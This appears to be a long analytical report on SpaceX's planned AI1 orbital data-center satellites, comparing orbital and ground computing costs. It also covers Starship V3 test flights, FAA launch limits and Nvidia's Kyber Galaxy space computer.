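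Once SpaceX reuses at least part of the rocket, the differences in launch cost become small compared with $4.4 million worth of chips. Van Berkel reaches a similar conclusion for a whole gigawatt, which he estimates would cost $2 billion to launch at $200 per kilogram. These estimates hold only if the satellites are as light as SpaceX says, since an AI1 that weighed twice as much would cost twice as much to launch.

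The launch price may not fall steadily. A 2026 study in the journal *PNAS Nexus* covered 4,405 launches since 1960 and found that the average cost fell by 21.2 percent with each doubling of total payload, close to the 20 percent Google found for SpaceX. But most of the drop came in a few jumps when new rockets appeared, and costs fell little between the 1970s and about 2000. A reusable Starship could be the next jump, but the average rate is of little use in predicting when it will happen.

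Estimates of the launch price at which orbit becomes competitive vary. Forethought's is about $100 per kilogram, while a McKinsey analysis of Starcloud's business put it at $500, according to TechTarget's *When orbital AI data centers become business reality*. In the AI1 example, even free launch wouldn't make orbit competitive, so a threshold means little without the satellite price and failure rate used to calculate it.

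### Why the studies disagree

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, has called data centers in orbit "ridiculous". He competes with Musk, but in every detailed estimate for current technology, computing in orbit costs far more than computing on the ground. People disagree about how the costs will compare over the next ten years.

| Study | Orbit | Ground | Orbit ÷ ground |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nishball and colleagues, 2026, per GPU-hour | $10.91 | $2.49 | 4.4 |
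| Andrew McCalip, per gigawatt over five years | $51.1 billion | $15.9 billion | 3.2 |
| Deutsche Bank, 2027, per gigawatt without chips | $115 billion | $20 billion | 6 |
| Deutsche Bank, 2029, with AI1 | $27 billion | $23 billion | 1.2 |
| Deutsche Bank, 2032, with a successor | $15 billion | $25 billion | 0.6 |
| Forethought, $250 per kg launch, with chips | $48.2 billion | $37.6 billion | 1.3 |
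| Forethought, $100 per kg launch | $35.0 billion | $37.6 billion | 0.9 |
| Forethought, $50 per kg launch | $30.3 billion | $37.6 billion | 0.8 |

McCalip, who heads research at the space manufacturer Varda, publishes a cost model that anyone can adjust. His figures here are from July 20. His ground total is too low to include AI chips, which cost more than $20 billion per gigawatt in the other studies. Adding Forethought's $25.6 billion for chips to both his orbital and ground totals lowers the ratio between them from 3.2 to about 1.8. Deutsche Bank's sixfold gap also leaves out chips, so it overstates the difference for a customer, who has to pay for them too.

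Nishball and colleagues, whose study came out five days before the AI1 video, priced a small satellite with 16 GPUs built from current technology. It costs $4.1 million, including $1.6 million for the launch, while the same computers on the ground cost $1.4 million, including their share of the building. At the Falcon 9 prices they give, $1.6 million would launch about a tonne, so their satellite supplies around 30 kilowatts per tonne, compared with the 70 SpaceX claims for AI1. The satellite itself costs about $49,000 per kilowatt, almost four times Deutsche Bank's figure for AI1. If SpaceX achieves both the higher power per tonne and the lower satellite cost per kilowatt, most of the fourfold gap disappears.

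Investors want a higher return on an untested technology, so the study assumes a 15 percent annual return for orbit and 10.3 percent for the ground. As a result, nearly identical computers cost $2.00 per GPU-hour in space and $1.81 on Earth. The study then adds 20 percent for spare GPUs and assumes that radiation takes the satellite offline 5 percent of the time.

In the study's main scenario, computing in orbit costs about 30 percent more than on the ground in the early 2030s and about the same by around 2040. In a second scenario, named after Musk, the costs are nearly equal by the early 2030s because building on the ground becomes much harder and more expensive. Both scenarios assume that engineers solve the reliability problems and that chip production grows very quickly, and the study describes both scenarios as optimistic.

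Deutsche Bank is more favorable to orbit, partly because of how it counts the ground data center. It starts from $38 billion to build one gigawatt, including $21 billion of chips, and $0.9 billion a year to run it. Over five years, the cost without chips is

(38 − 21) + 5 × 0.9 = $21.5 billion

This comparison charges the whole $17 billion building to the first five years, after which the satellites have burned up but the building is still there. If the building lasts 15 years, only a third of its cost belongs in the comparison, and the total falls to about $10 billion. With the same correction to the bank's figures for later years, AI1 would cost about 2.5 times as much as computing on the ground in 2029, and its successor would cost about a quarter more in 2032. Orbit would be cheaper only with the bank's third generation of satellites, which the bank expects to cost $43 per kilogram to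 launch.

Forethought already spreads the cost of its buildings over 20 years, so that correction doesn't apply, and it still finds parity at a launch price of around $100. It assumes cheaper satellites, at $9.4 billion per gigawatt without the chips, including launch and an extra 38 percent to make up for failures. The model above puts AI1 at about $16 billion before any allowance for failures. Nobody has built a satellite like this, and SpaceX hasn't published what Starlink V3 costs, so it's hard to tell which figure is closer to the real cost.

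*Orbital Data Centers*, by the physicist Slava Turyshev of NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, turns the problem around and calculates how much a satellite may cost. In simplified form, orbit can compete only if

(launch price + build price per kilogram) × kilograms per kilowatt + communications + operations ≤ cost of ground infrastructure per kilowatt

If a satellite weighs 40 kilograms per kilowatt and the ground alternative costs $10,000 to $40,000 per kilowatt, SpaceX could spend $250 to $1,000 per kilogram to build and launch the satellite. AI1 is supposed to weigh only about 14 kilograms per kilowatt, which would raise the limit to between $700 and $2,800 per kilogram. At Deutsche Bank's build price and a launch price of $200 per kilogram, AI1 would cost about $1,100 per kilogram, which is within that range. The satellite's low weight may therefore matter as much as the cheap rocket,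 and SpaceX has demonstrated neither. Turyshev considers computing for users on Earth the hardest case for orbit. He expects satellites to process data collected in space, or to share hardware with a communications network, much earlier.

### Investors' odds

Investors had to value orbital computing before anyone could test these estimates. In early June the research company Morningstar valued SpaceX at $780 billion, less than half of the $1.75 trillion implied by its share price. Quartz (2026) reported that rockets and Starlink accounted for $611 billion and the AI business for $170 billion. The AI figure is an average of three scenarios, weighted 7 percent for a "Moonshot", 50 percent for a base case and 43 percent for a "No Go".

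Only the Moonshot comes close to the offering price, and it requires both a rapidly reusable Starship and competitive orbital data centers. In Morningstar's full report, Owens, Sharma and Daad (2026) argue that the price treats SpaceX's most ambitious targets as nearly certain. The 7 percent figure is a judgment, but to justify paying $135 a share, a buyer would have had to assume a much higher one or value SpaceX's other businesses more highly.

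If orbital computing succeeds, Morningstar expects about 48,000 satellites of 50 kilowatts each by 2035. Together they would supply 2.4 gigawatts, an amount SpaceX would launch in nine days at the rate Musk wants to reach by the end of 2029. Morningstar estimates their revenue at $47 billion a year, or about $19,600 per kilowatt. AI1 would cost less than that in the model above, so SpaceX could make money in orbit even if computing there stayed more expensive than on the ground, provided it had customers who couldn't get enough computing elsewhere.

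### Paying more to start sooner

Such customers exist in 2026. A GPU rents for about $3 an hour, or $12,000 per kilowatt-year, according to Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues. They expect SpaceX to charge $30,000 to $50,000 per kilowatt-year for large amounts of computing that it can deliver within months. The best argument for AI1 is therefore that it could supply computing sooner than data centers on the ground. Patrick Bowen, chief executive of the chip startup Neurophos, told TechTarget that SpaceX doesn't have to be cheaper: "It just needs to be faster." SpaceX also advertises its satellites as "the fastest way to scale".

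Data centers on the ground do face long delays. Forethought reports waits of up to five years for a grid connection in many parts of the United States, and Nishball and colleagues give about seven years for northern Virginia, which has more data centers than anywhere else. They expect US grids to run out of spare capacity in 2027 and to be about 40 gigawatts short by 2030. According to Bowen, lead times for generators are approaching a decade.

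An earlier start could offset the extra cost of computing in orbit. In the model, AI1 costs $5,000 more per kilowatt-year than a data center on the ground, or about $19,000 more per kilowatt over its life. Nishball and colleagues estimate that starting a 200-megawatt site six months early is worth $400 million to $500 million, or $2,000 to $2,500 per kilowatt. At that rate, a satellite would have to start working more than four years before the ground site. Orbit could therefore be the better choice for a company facing a wait that long for grid power. At the prices SpaceX may be able to charge in a shortage, five to eight months of extra revenue would cover the extra cost.

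Most large AI companies no longer wait in line, however, and SpaceX is the best example. It built the first 300 megawatts of Colossus in 122 days. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues followed two newer projects in satellite images:

- The gas power plant in Southaven, Mississippi, grew from 27 turbines to 69 between February and July 2026, which raised its output from about 495 megawatts to more than 1,200.
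- A new data center nicknamed MiniHard, where walls started going up in March, was on course to reach 450 to 500 megawatts in about five months.

At Musk's 2027 target of one gigawatt per year, SpaceX would need five to six months to launch as much computing as MiniHard holds. Launching would then add computing about as fast as construction at one site on the ground, but SpaceX can build at several sites at once, as its plans for 2027 require.

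Gas turbines could run short, as Bowen warns. But Nishball and colleagues count six or seven types of on-site generation, including engines and fuel cells, that have separate supply chains, and expect them to supply tens of gigawatts a year by 2027. Former bitcoin mines and other sites that already have power could add another 8 to 10 gigawatts. Nishball and colleagues think data center capacity outside China could grow from 89 gigawatts in 2026 to as much as 338 in 2030.

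These workarounds cost more, but not enough to make AI1 competitive. On-site power costs up to $170 per megawatt-hour, about twice the price in the model, and sites that generate their own power cost up to $20,000 per kilowatt to build. With both figures, computing on the ground costs $11,600 per kilowatt-year, still well below AI1's $14,800. The ground figure probably counts the generators twice, which would overstate the cost. If only the electricity price changed, it would have to rise more than fivefold, to almost $500 per megawatt-hour, for computing on the ground to cost as much as AI1.

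Bowen also said that companies are close to the point where "even if GPUs were free, you can't turn them on." Nishball and colleagues instead expect tens of gigawatts of spare data center capacity over the next few years because factories can't make chips fast enough to fill it. In that case, SpaceX would gain little time by launching its GPUs, which could start work sooner in Tennessee.

The argument from speed gets stronger if local opposition to data centers spreads. A single federal license can cover a million satellites, while each data center on the ground needs its own permits and can face opposition from its neighbors. But a developer rejected by one county can try another county or country, whereas SpaceX depends on a few federal agencies for the whole constellation. Forethought reported that, as of May 2026, the Federal Aviation Administration's approvals for Starship's launch sites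 allowed 145 flights a year. At 100 tonnes per flight and 70 kilowatts per tonne, that is enough to launch one gigawatt a year if Starship carries nothing else.

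## Starship V3: the rocket the plan depends on

SpaceX can launch AI1 in large numbers only with Starship, which was still a test vehicle in December 2026. Starship reached orbit for the first time in September, and in November SpaceX brought an upper stage back from orbit to its launch tower. But the rocket had flown only four times that year, and launching one gigawatt of AI1 satellites per year would take at least 140 flights.

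### Too big for Falcon 9

SpaceX wrote in its prospectus that its Falcon rockets can't deploy Starlink V3 satellites, as The Space Review's *Starships are meant to eventually fly* (2026) noted. AI1's solar array is more than twice the size of a V3 satellite's, and AI1 also has large radiators. Solar blankets fold into a thin stack, but stiff radiator panels with liquid running through them can't bend, so the rocket's width limits the size of each panel. Starship is 9 meters wide, while a Falcon 9's nose cone is 5.2 meters wide.

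Weight would rule out Falcon 9 anyway. SpaceX put 2,213 tonnes into orbit with 170 launches in 2025, an average of 13 tonnes per launch. One gigawatt of AI1 satellites should weigh about 14,000 tonnes, which would take more than 1,000 launches at that average. SpaceX also has to build a new upper stage for every Falcon 9 launch. The launch prices that would make AI1 competitive are based on a fully reusable rocket.

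### Two stages and a tower with arms

Starship V3 is 124 meters tall and should carry about 100 tonnes to orbit, according to Scientific American. The first stage, the Super Heavy booster, has 33 Raptor engines that burn methane with liquid oxygen. The upper stage, which SpaceX calls Ship, has six, three of them built to work in a vacuum.

Ship lights its engines while still attached to the booster, a step called hot staging. The booster then turns around and uses 13 engines to cancel its forward speed and fly back, as the reference page *SpaceX Starship* describes. It hovers beside the launch tower until two mechanical arms close around it. Ship continues to orbit and releases its satellites. It then fires an engine to slow down, falls through the atmosphere behind a shield of ceramic tiles, and returns to the arms as well. Catching both vehicles saves the weight of landing legs, which matters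 most on Ship because every kilogram of legs would replace a kilogram of payload.

The satellites leave one at a time through a slot in Ship's side. A folded AI1 would have to be flat enough to fit through the slot, or SpaceX would have to build a larger door.

The previous version, V2, lost its upper stage, Ship, on three flights in a row in 2025. *The world's biggest rocket* (Dinner, 2026) describes V3 as a complete redesign. The new Raptor 3 engines give the booster more than 18 million pounds of thrust (about 8,200 tonnes-force). A fuel pipe as big as a Falcon 9 first stage lets all 33 engines start faster and at the same time. SpaceX also changed Ship's propulsion system to prevent the fires that broke out on some V2 flights.

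Other changes make the rocket easier to reuse. The ring between the stages now stays on the booster, whereas V2 dropped it into the sea on every flight. The booster has three steering fins instead of four, each about 50 percent larger, and the tower's arms will hold it by these fins. Ship has its own permanent catch points, according to New Space Economy.

Starship V2 gave up some of its cargo space for larger propellant tanks, and New Space Economy reports that V3 continues this trade. This makes the rocket less suitable for AI1, because a smaller cargo space suits dense cargo better than satellites with 600 square meters of folded panels.

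### The flights of 2026

SpaceX launched the first V3 on May 22, a day after a stuck pin on the launch tower stopped an earlier attempt. This was Flight 12, counting all versions of Starship. It followed a suborbital path ending in the Indian Ocean, and SpaceX did not plan to recover either stage, PBS reported.

One of the booster's engines shut down about 100 seconds after liftoff, and several more failed when the booster tried to turn back. The booster hit the Gulf of Mexico at nearly 1,500 kilometers per hour. Ship also lost an engine, but the other five burned for an extra minute and kept it on an acceptable path. Ship released 20 dummy Starlink satellites and two small craft with cameras, splashed down gently after 66 minutes, and then tipped over and exploded as expected. SpaceX skipped a planned test of restarting an engine in space. Ship needs to be able to do this to leave orbit.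 Otherwise, more than 100 tonnes of steel could come down anywhere along its path. The Space Review concluded that SpaceX might need another suborbital flight first.

SpaceX launched Flight 13 on July 24. An attempt the week before had stopped at the last second because some booster engines failed to ignite, and SpaceX replaced six of them. Fortune (2026) reported that Ship released 20 real Starlink V3 satellites and splashed down so softly that it was still floating when the webcast ended.

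Flight 14, on September 28, was the first to reach orbit. Wall (2026) reported in *SpaceX pushes next Starship launch back to Sept. 28* that SpaceX planned to release 26 Starlink satellites during a flight of about 10 hours. Not everything went as planned, but Smith (2026) reported in *Starship IFT-15 is in Orbit* that Ship came down under control in the Indian Ocean. SpaceX could now choose where Ship would land after an orbital flight and try to return the next one to the launch site.

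SpaceX launched Flight 15 on November 13 with another 26 Starlink V3 satellites and wanted to recover both stages for the first time. SpaceX said the booster's burn back toward the tower ended early because of "low fuel mass" (EconoTimes, *SpaceX Catches Starship as Flight 15 Booster Diverts Offshore*, 2026). The company canceled the catch and sent the booster to the Gulf, where it exploded, reportedly before it reached the water.

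Ship had to circle the Earth 14 times before returning because the Earth turns beneath its orbit, and almost a day passes before its path crosses Texas again from the right direction. The tower caught it on November 14 after a 22.5-hour flight, according to Aviation Week's *Starship Flight 15 Ends With First Ship Tower Catch* (2026).

Catching Ship, the upper stage, matters more than losing the booster. SpaceX had already caught boosters from earlier Starship versions on Flights 5, 7 and 8, and it has landed Falcon 9 boosters hundreds of times, but nobody had ever brought back the upper stage of a rocket this size from orbit in one piece. Still, SpaceX has not yet recovered a V3 booster, and one flight isn't enough to show how reliably it can catch Ship.

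SpaceX plans to launch Starship Flight 16 no earlier than December 16, carrying 26 more Starlink V3 satellites, according to 林 (2026), *SpaceX年底發射排程滿檔 星艦第16次試飛預計12月中旬登場*. SpaceX test-fired the engines in early December.

### How many satellites fit

SpaceX hasn't said how many AI1 satellites would fit on one Starship. If each weighs 2.1 tonnes, a Starship carrying 100 tonnes could lift 47. At a peak power of 150 kilowatts per satellite, launching one gigawatt of capacity a year would take about 142 flights.

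That estimate is too optimistic in two ways. A rocket launching east gets a push from the Earth's rotation, while one bound for a sun-synchronous orbit has to fly slightly against it. From Florida, the difference is about 0.5 kilometers per second. If an empty Ship weighs 150 tonnes and has to supply all the extra speed itself, its payload would fall from 100 tonnes to roughly 70, enough for 33 satellites.

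The payload bay may fill up even sooner. SpaceX says Starship can carry 60 Starlink V3 satellites, which would weigh about 106 tonnes in total. AI1's solar arrays and radiators have 2.8 times the panel area of a V3 satellite. A folded AI1 would probably take up two to three times as much room as a V3, so 20 to 30 would fit in the same bay. Flights 14 and 15 each carried 26 V3 satellites, or about 46 tonnes. That may reflect caution on test flights more than the size of the bay, but 26 also happens to be a reasonable guess for how many AI1s would fit.

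| Satellites per flight | Basis | Flights a year for 1 gigawatt at 150 kW each | At 120 kW each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 47 | 100 tonnes of payload | 142 | 177 |
| 33 | About 70 tonnes to a sun-synchronous orbit | 202 | 253 |
| 26 | Number of Starlink V3 satellites on recent flights | 256 | 321 |

Volume is therefore likely to be a slightly tighter limit than mass for the June design. In that case, making AI1 lighter would not reduce the number of flights unless it also folded into a smaller package. How compactly it folds also affects the launch cost per satellite, because a half-empty rocket costs nearly as much to fly as a full one.

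### Launch limits, and a site that faces the wrong way

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) licenses commercial launches and reviews their environmental effects. In October it began reviewing SpaceX's plans for Starbase, the South Texas site where every Starship so far has launched. The FAA's *Notice of Intent to Prepare a Programmatic Environmental Impact Statement* (2026) lists the current limit there as 25 launches a year. SpaceX wants to raise it to 100 and, within several years, to 456. The limits for Florida come from earlier government reviews.

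| Site | Starship launches allowed per year | Proposed |
|---|---|---|
| Starbase, Texas | 25 | 100, later 456 |
| Kennedy Space Center, Florida | 44 | – |
| Cape Canaveral, Florida | 76 | – |
| Total | 145 | 220, later 576 |

The current total of 145 would just cover the 142 flights in the most favorable case. But the Texas launches probably can't deliver AI1 to its planned orbit. The FAA's notice limits the direction of launch to between 40 and 115 degrees, where 0 is north and 90 is east. The tilt of an orbit to the equator depends on this direction and on the latitude of the site, which for Starbase is 26 degrees:

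cos(tilt) = cos(latitude) × sin(direction)

The permitted launch directions give orbits tilted between 26 and 55 degrees. A sun-synchronous orbit at 600 kilometers needs a tilt of about 98 degrees. Turning the orbit by the remaining 43 degrees after launch would take a change in velocity of about 5.5 kilometers per second, nearly three quarters of the satellite's orbital speed. Neither Ship nor AI1 could make that change. A rocket launched from Starbase straight toward the right orbit would have to fly south over Mexico.

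Florida is more promising. Since 2020, some Falcon 9s launched from there have reached near-polar orbits by turning south along the coast and flying over Cuba, but regulators would have to accept the same route for Starship, a much larger rocket. SpaceX launches most of its polar missions from California, where it has no working Starship pad.

If only the Florida launches count, SpaceX is limited to 120 launches a year. Those would deliver about 470 megawatts a year with 26 satellites per flight, or 850 megawatts with 47. SpaceX would therefore need new approvals even to reach its first target of one gigawatt per year. Starbase could still launch other satellites, which would free the Florida pads for AI1. It could also launch to the orbits tilted by 30 degrees that SpaceX included in its FCC application, though satellites there would spend far more time in shadow.

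For people who live near the Texas site, the proposed increase could mean an average of almost two launches or landings a night. The FAA's notice allows up to 912 landings along with the 456 launches, and the FAA assumes that half of them would happen between 10 p.m. and 7 a.m. The agency moved its public meetings online and extended the comment period to December 7, according to Jspace News' *FAA extends Starbase comments on SpaceX Starship plan* (2026). It has not yet published a draft of the review.

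SpaceX may not always have to wait for a full environmental review. In July the FAA proposed easing the environmental rules for launches, according to *FAA seeks to ease environmental reviews for commercial space launches* (Pawlyk, 2026). Under the proposal, the agency could waive requirements from 13 federal laws, including the Endangered Species Act and the Clean Air Act. In *The Launch Rate Is Going Up. Our Oversight Should Too*, Johnson (2026) objects that an environmental review is "how we find out what happens" when a rocket launches. She adds that the FAA's forecasts range from 500 to 10,000 launches a year, which makes it hard to judge what a waiver would permit.

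Even if the FAA approved everything SpaceX has asked for and all 576 flights could reach the right orbit, they would carry between 2.2 and 4.1 gigawatts of AI1 satellites a year. Musk wants to reach 10 gigawatts a year by the end of 2028. SpaceX's long-term goal is more than 10,000 flights a year, each carrying over 200 tonnes, according to cislunarspace.cn's *SpaceX Charts Starship V3 Roadmap After Historic Debut* (2026). That would require many more launch sites.

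### From one flight a month to several a week

The limits hardly matter for now because Starship flies so rarely. The gaps between the four flights of 2026 were 63, 66 and 46 days. Lausson (2026) noted in *Le vol 16 de la fusée géante Starship en 33 jours* that if Flight 16 launches on December 16, it will come 33 days after Flight 15, the shortest gap so far. At that pace, Starship would fly 11 times a year. Launching one gigawatt of AI1 satellites per year would take 13 to 29 times as many flights.

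Falcon 9 is the best evidence that SpaceX can launch a rocket at such rates. It flew about 165 times in 2025, its record year, so the company knows how to prepare, launch and recover a rocket almost every other day. But after first reusing a Falcon 9 booster in March 2017, SpaceX took until 2024 to launch more than 100 of the rockets in a year. Starship would have to fly at least 12 times in December 2027 alone to reach Musk's target on time, and about 27 times if each flight carried 26 satellites and SpaceX counted average power.

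Musk's nearer target of about 1,000 Starlink V3 satellites in orbit around the second quarter of 2027 is an early test. Flights 14 and 15 carried 52 in total. At 26 satellites per flight, SpaceX would need 36 more flights by the end of June, or more than five a month. At the full 60 per flight, it would need 16. Either pace would be a big jump from one flight a month, and a delay of a few months would not be surprising.

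AI1 would also have to share Starship with other programs. SpaceX expects to start launching new satellites for mobile phones on Starship in 2027, and NASA has hired the company to land astronauts on the Moon in late 2028. Each Moon mission needs several extra Starships to refuel the lander in orbit, which SpaceX has not yet attempted. Tunguz points out that one Falcon 9 booster has flown again 34 times, and Starship will need similar reuse to serve all these programs.

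### What reuse still has to show

SpaceX has never flown a Ship twice. It has reused boosters, but slowly. The booster on Flight 11, in October 2025, had flown seven months earlier, and 24 of its 33 engines were from that earlier flight, according to Spaceflight Now's *Starship • Flight 11*. That booster was a V2. Flight 16 will use a new booster and a new Ship.

The time each Ship needs between flights determines how many SpaceX must own. Flying 256 times a year would take 21 Ships if each needed a month to get ready again, and about 150 if each needed seven months. If Ships could not be reused, SpaceX would have to build 256 a year, with more than 1,500 engines. It used five new Ships between Flights 12 and 16, about one every seven weeks.

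The heat shield is the main reason Ship is harder to reuse than a booster. A booster separates at around 1.5 kilometers per second, while Ship returns from orbit at almost 8. Because energy rises with the square of speed, Ship has to get rid of nearly 30 times as much energy per kilogram, and most of it heats the air in front of the tiles. The Space Shuttle survived the same heat with similar tiles, but workers had to inspect and repair them after each mission. The shortest time between two launches of the same Shuttle was 54 days.

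SpaceX wants heat shield tiles that need almost no work between flights. Until November it could study them only with cameras, because every Ship that survived reentry ended up in the ocean. The Ship from Flight 15 is the first that engineers can take apart after a return from orbit. SpaceX hasn't published what they found, and it's hard to predict from one flight how the tiles will hold up over ten. Flying that Ship again without replacing much of its heat shield would be better evidence that the tiles can be reused than catching another Ship.

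Nobody outside SpaceX knows what a Starship flight costs. The company has spent $15 billion on the program, including $3 billion in 2025, when it flew five times. That year's spending works out to $600 million per flight, but much of it paid for design work and test equipment, so a regular launch would cost far less. The satellite market analyst Tim Farrar estimated in May that a flight might cost as much as $100 million without full reuse, or $1,000 per kilogram, according to *Starship’s path to reusability looks murky after SpaceX’s S-1* (2026). He added that how fast SpaceX can build upper stages would then limit the number of flights.

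At $200 per kilogram, a full load of 100 tonnes would cost $20 million to launch. But 26 AI1 satellites weigh only 55 tonnes, so a $20 million flight would cost about $370 per kilogram. To launch them for $200 per kilogram, SpaceX would have to fly Starship, the largest rocket in the world, for $11 million, about a sixth of the $67 million that Tunguz gives for a Falcon 9 launch.

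## October to December 2026: the enlarged satellite, Nvidia's Kyber Galaxy and the launch date

While SpaceX was getting Starship into orbit and back, it enlarged the design of AI1. By December 2026 the planned solar arrays had grown from 150 kilowatts to more than 250, and Nvidia had announced the computer for the satellite. SpaceX now expected to launch the first satellites at the end of 2027, about when Musk had wanted to be launching several hundred a month.

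### Where the larger numbers come from

At the start of October, Musk wrote on X that each AI1 would have more than 250 kilowatts of solar power (Jin, 2026, *Каждый спутник Star Mind от Маска получит панели мощностью свыше 250 кВт*). He said this was about 20 percent more than the International Space Station produces, which implies about 208 kilowatts for the station. The station's original solar wings produced roughly 240 kilowatts when new and have weakened since, so the comparison is reasonable.

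The new wingspan of more than 75 meters is less certain. It appears to come from the post Musk was answering, which compared the sizes of SpaceX's satellites, from about 11 meters for an early Starlink to about 60 meters for Starlink V3.

Heffernan (2026), in *One Million Satellites, 175 Gigawatts*, gives the compute payload's power as 175 kilowatts on average and 250 at peak. He lists these figures with the terms of SpaceX's November license and credits the trade publications Via Satellite and Aviation Week. The figures probably come from a SpaceX filing, but Heffernan reports them secondhand. The average falls within Jin's range of 160 to 210 kilowatts, which is based on earlier statements by SpaceX and Musk. On November 26, the Chinese business news outlet Yicai still gave the June figures of 120 and 150 kilowatts, in an article by 胡 (2026), *SpaceX获首张“太空数据中心许可证”，马斯克太空算力愿景更近了*.

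Starlink is another source of confusion. The headline of SatNews' *SpaceX Unveils 250 kW Starlink Gen3 AI Satellites* (2026) combines 250 kilowatts with 10 terabits per second of throughput. Starlink satellites need high throughput because they serve internet customers directly. The figure to use for AI1's laser links is still about one terabit per second, which Musk gave in June.

| | June design | By December 2026 | Basis for the newer figure |
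|---|---|---|---|
| Solar array output | 150 kW | More than 250 kW | Musk's post |
| Wingspan | 70 m | More than 75 m | Probably the post Musk answered |
| Average compute power | 120 kW | 175 kW | Reports of the license |
| Peak compute power | 150 kW | 250 kW | Reports of the license |
| Solar array area | 600 m² | 1,000 m² | Calculated |
| Radiator panel area | 110 m² | 160 to 230 m² | Calculated |
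| Satellite mass | 2.1 tonnes | 3.6 tonnes | Calculated |
| Satellites for 1 gigawatt, average power | 8,300 | 5,700 | Calculated |
| Satellites for 1 gigawatt, peak power | 6,700 | 4,000 | Calculated |

In the June column, the array area, the mass and the satellite counts are calculations too, while the other figures come from SpaceX.

### More spare power, but much more heat

Generating 250 kilowatts takes 1,000 square meters of panel at the 250 watts per square meter SpaceX assumed in June. The span grew by only about 7 percent, so the wings must be about 14 to 15 meters wide instead of 9 or 10. That would still fit within the June design's height of 20 meters.

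The larger arrays fix much of the June design's power shortage. If lasers and other equipment add 10 percent to the chips' consumption, the satellite needs about 193 kilowatts at average load. That leaves 57 kilowatts to spare, compared with 18 in the June design. If the cells lose 8 percent of their output a year, the array can supply the full average load for about three years instead of one and a half. It could do so for five years if the cells lost no more than about 5 percent a year.

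Eclipses also become less of a problem. On the darkest orbits at 600 kilometers, the array's average output is

250 × (97 − 21) ÷ 97 ≈ 196 kilowatts

which is just above the 193 the satellite needs. A new AI1 could therefore keep computing through the Earth's shadow, at least if its battery wasted almost no energy. The battery would have to hold about 135 kilowatt-hours and would weigh 700 to 900 kilograms, so pausing the chips still looks like the better choice. Jin reports that a battery will support the peaks, which makes sense because 250 kilowatts of computing plus the other equipment comes to about 275.

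The radiators also have to grow, although neither Jin nor Heffernan gives a new area. Nvidia's coolant limits allow a radiator surface of about 55 °C. At that temperature, AI1 would need about 160 square meters of panel to shed its average load and 230 to shed its peak load indefinitely. If SpaceX kept the June radiators, their surface would have to reach 86 °C at average load and 118 °C at peak, which is much too hot for the chips.

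### Fewer satellites, but not fewer launches

If SpaceX still achieves 70 kilowatts per tonne, and the ratio still refers to peak power, the larger satellite weighs about 3.6 tonnes. Updating the rough mass budget for the June design with 1,000 square meters of solar array, 180 square meters of radiator and a half-tonne computer (Nvidia's figure) gives a total of 2.7 to 3.9 tonnes, or 64 to 93 kilowatts per tonne. SpaceX's ratio looks somewhat easier to reach than in June, because the body, thrusters and lasers make up a smaller share of the larger satellite's mass. This assumes that those parts don't have to get heavier, which is optimistic with wings this wide.

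Gigasat would need to finish a satellite about every 92 minutes, instead of every 63, to launch one gigawatt of average power a year. But it would have to make 5.7 million square meters of solar array a year, up from 5.0 million, because a larger share of each satellite's capacity is now for short peaks.

SpaceX would not save any launches either. A Starship carrying 100 tonnes could lift 28 of the new satellites, and one carrying 70 tonnes to a sun-synchronous orbit could lift 19. If volume is the limit, a Starship could carry about 16, down from the earlier guess of 26, because each satellite has two thirds more panel to fold. One gigawatt of average power would therefore take 200 to 360 flights a year, compared with 177 to 321 for the June design.

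Jin mentions estimates of 30 to 50 satellites per flight, which fit the June design better. Fifty of the larger satellites would weigh about 180 tonnes, almost twice what Starship V3 should be able to carry.

The full million satellites would now have a combined average capacity of 175 gigawatts. Heffernan compares this with the world's data centers, which used 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025 according to the International Energy Agency. That is an average of about 55 gigawatts, so the constellation would use about three times as much.

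### Kyber Galaxy

SpaceX probably enlarged the satellite because of Nvidia's new chips. On December 1, at its GTC conference in Washington, NVIDIA (2026) announced Kyber Galaxy, a computer for orbital data centers that it is designing with SpaceX. It has 72 Rubin GPUs and 36 Vera CPUs, the same as the Vera Rubin NVL72 rack that Nvidia sells for use on the ground.

The CPUs matter more for AI agents than for a chatbot. Each Vera CPU has 88 cores, and Nvidia designed it to run the programs that agents call between queries to a model. An agent that can run these programs on the satellite doesn't have to wait for a reply from the ground at every step.

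Nvidia changed the rack in several ways for orbit:

- **Connections.** A ground rack links its computers through a spine full of cables. GeekRadar's *NVIDIA’s Kyber Galaxy fits 72 GPUs into a smaller box* (2026) explains that Kyber Galaxy instead uses a midplane, a circuit board into which 18 compute blades and nine switch blades plug. This saves space and should also leave fewer parts for the launch to shake loose.
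- **Materials.** In a vacuum, many plastics and glues release vapor that can settle on lenses and radiators. Nvidia chose materials that release very little, according to TechSpot's *Nvidia's Kyber Galaxy is a space-ready Vera Rubin NVL72* (2026).
- **Radiation.** Nvidia designed the system to tolerate radiation and to recover when a particle flips a bit. GeekRadar points out that users also need to know how often it will have to stop and recover.

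Nvidia wants Kyber Galaxy to have a third of the ground rack's mass and volume. Ian Buck, who runs Nvidia's data center computing business, told reporters that it weighs about half a tonne, which is consistent with the goal because a similar Nvidia rack weighs about 1.36 tonnes on the ground. Half a tonne is also five times the 100 kilograms that Dwarkesh had heard for a stripped-down rack, so the most optimistic figure in the June mass budget was too low. The mass and volume goals exclude the radiators and solar arrays, which will weigh several times as much as the computer.

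Buck compared the half tonne with the payload of a typical commercial satellite. The comparison is fair for weight but not for power, because even a Starlink V3 satellite produces only an estimated 50 kilowatts.

### One computer per satellite

Nvidia projects up to 3.6 exaflops per satellite, or 3.6 billion billion calculations a second, in a format called NVFP4 that stores each number in about four bits. Such rough numbers are often good enough for answering queries. Heffernan wrote that Nvidia had not said how many Kyber Galaxy systems each satellite would carry, but his own figures for the ground provide the answer. Nvidia's reference design for a 100-megawatt data center has about 40,000 Rubin GPUs that deliver about 2,000 exaflops, which is 0.05 exaflops and 2.5 kilowatts per GPU. For 72 GPUs:

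72 × 0.05 = 3.6 exaflops

72 × 2.5 = 180 kilowatts

The first result matches Nvidia's projection exactly, so each satellite should carry one system. The match also means that Nvidia is quoting the chips' full speed on the ground, with no allowance for heat, radiation or a weakening solar array. GeekRadar notes that Nvidia gives no figure for sustained performance.

Nvidia has not disclosed Kyber Galaxy's power draw, according to TechSpot. The estimate of 180 kilowatts includes some power for the data center's cooling, so the computer itself may need a little less. The estimate is still close to AI1's new average of 175 kilowatts and far above the June design's 120 kilowatts.

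Nvidia is extending CUDA, the programming system that most AI companies use, to the new computer. A customer could then move a model to orbit without rewriting it, which would make it easier for SpaceX to sell the capacity.

### Other buyers and other uses

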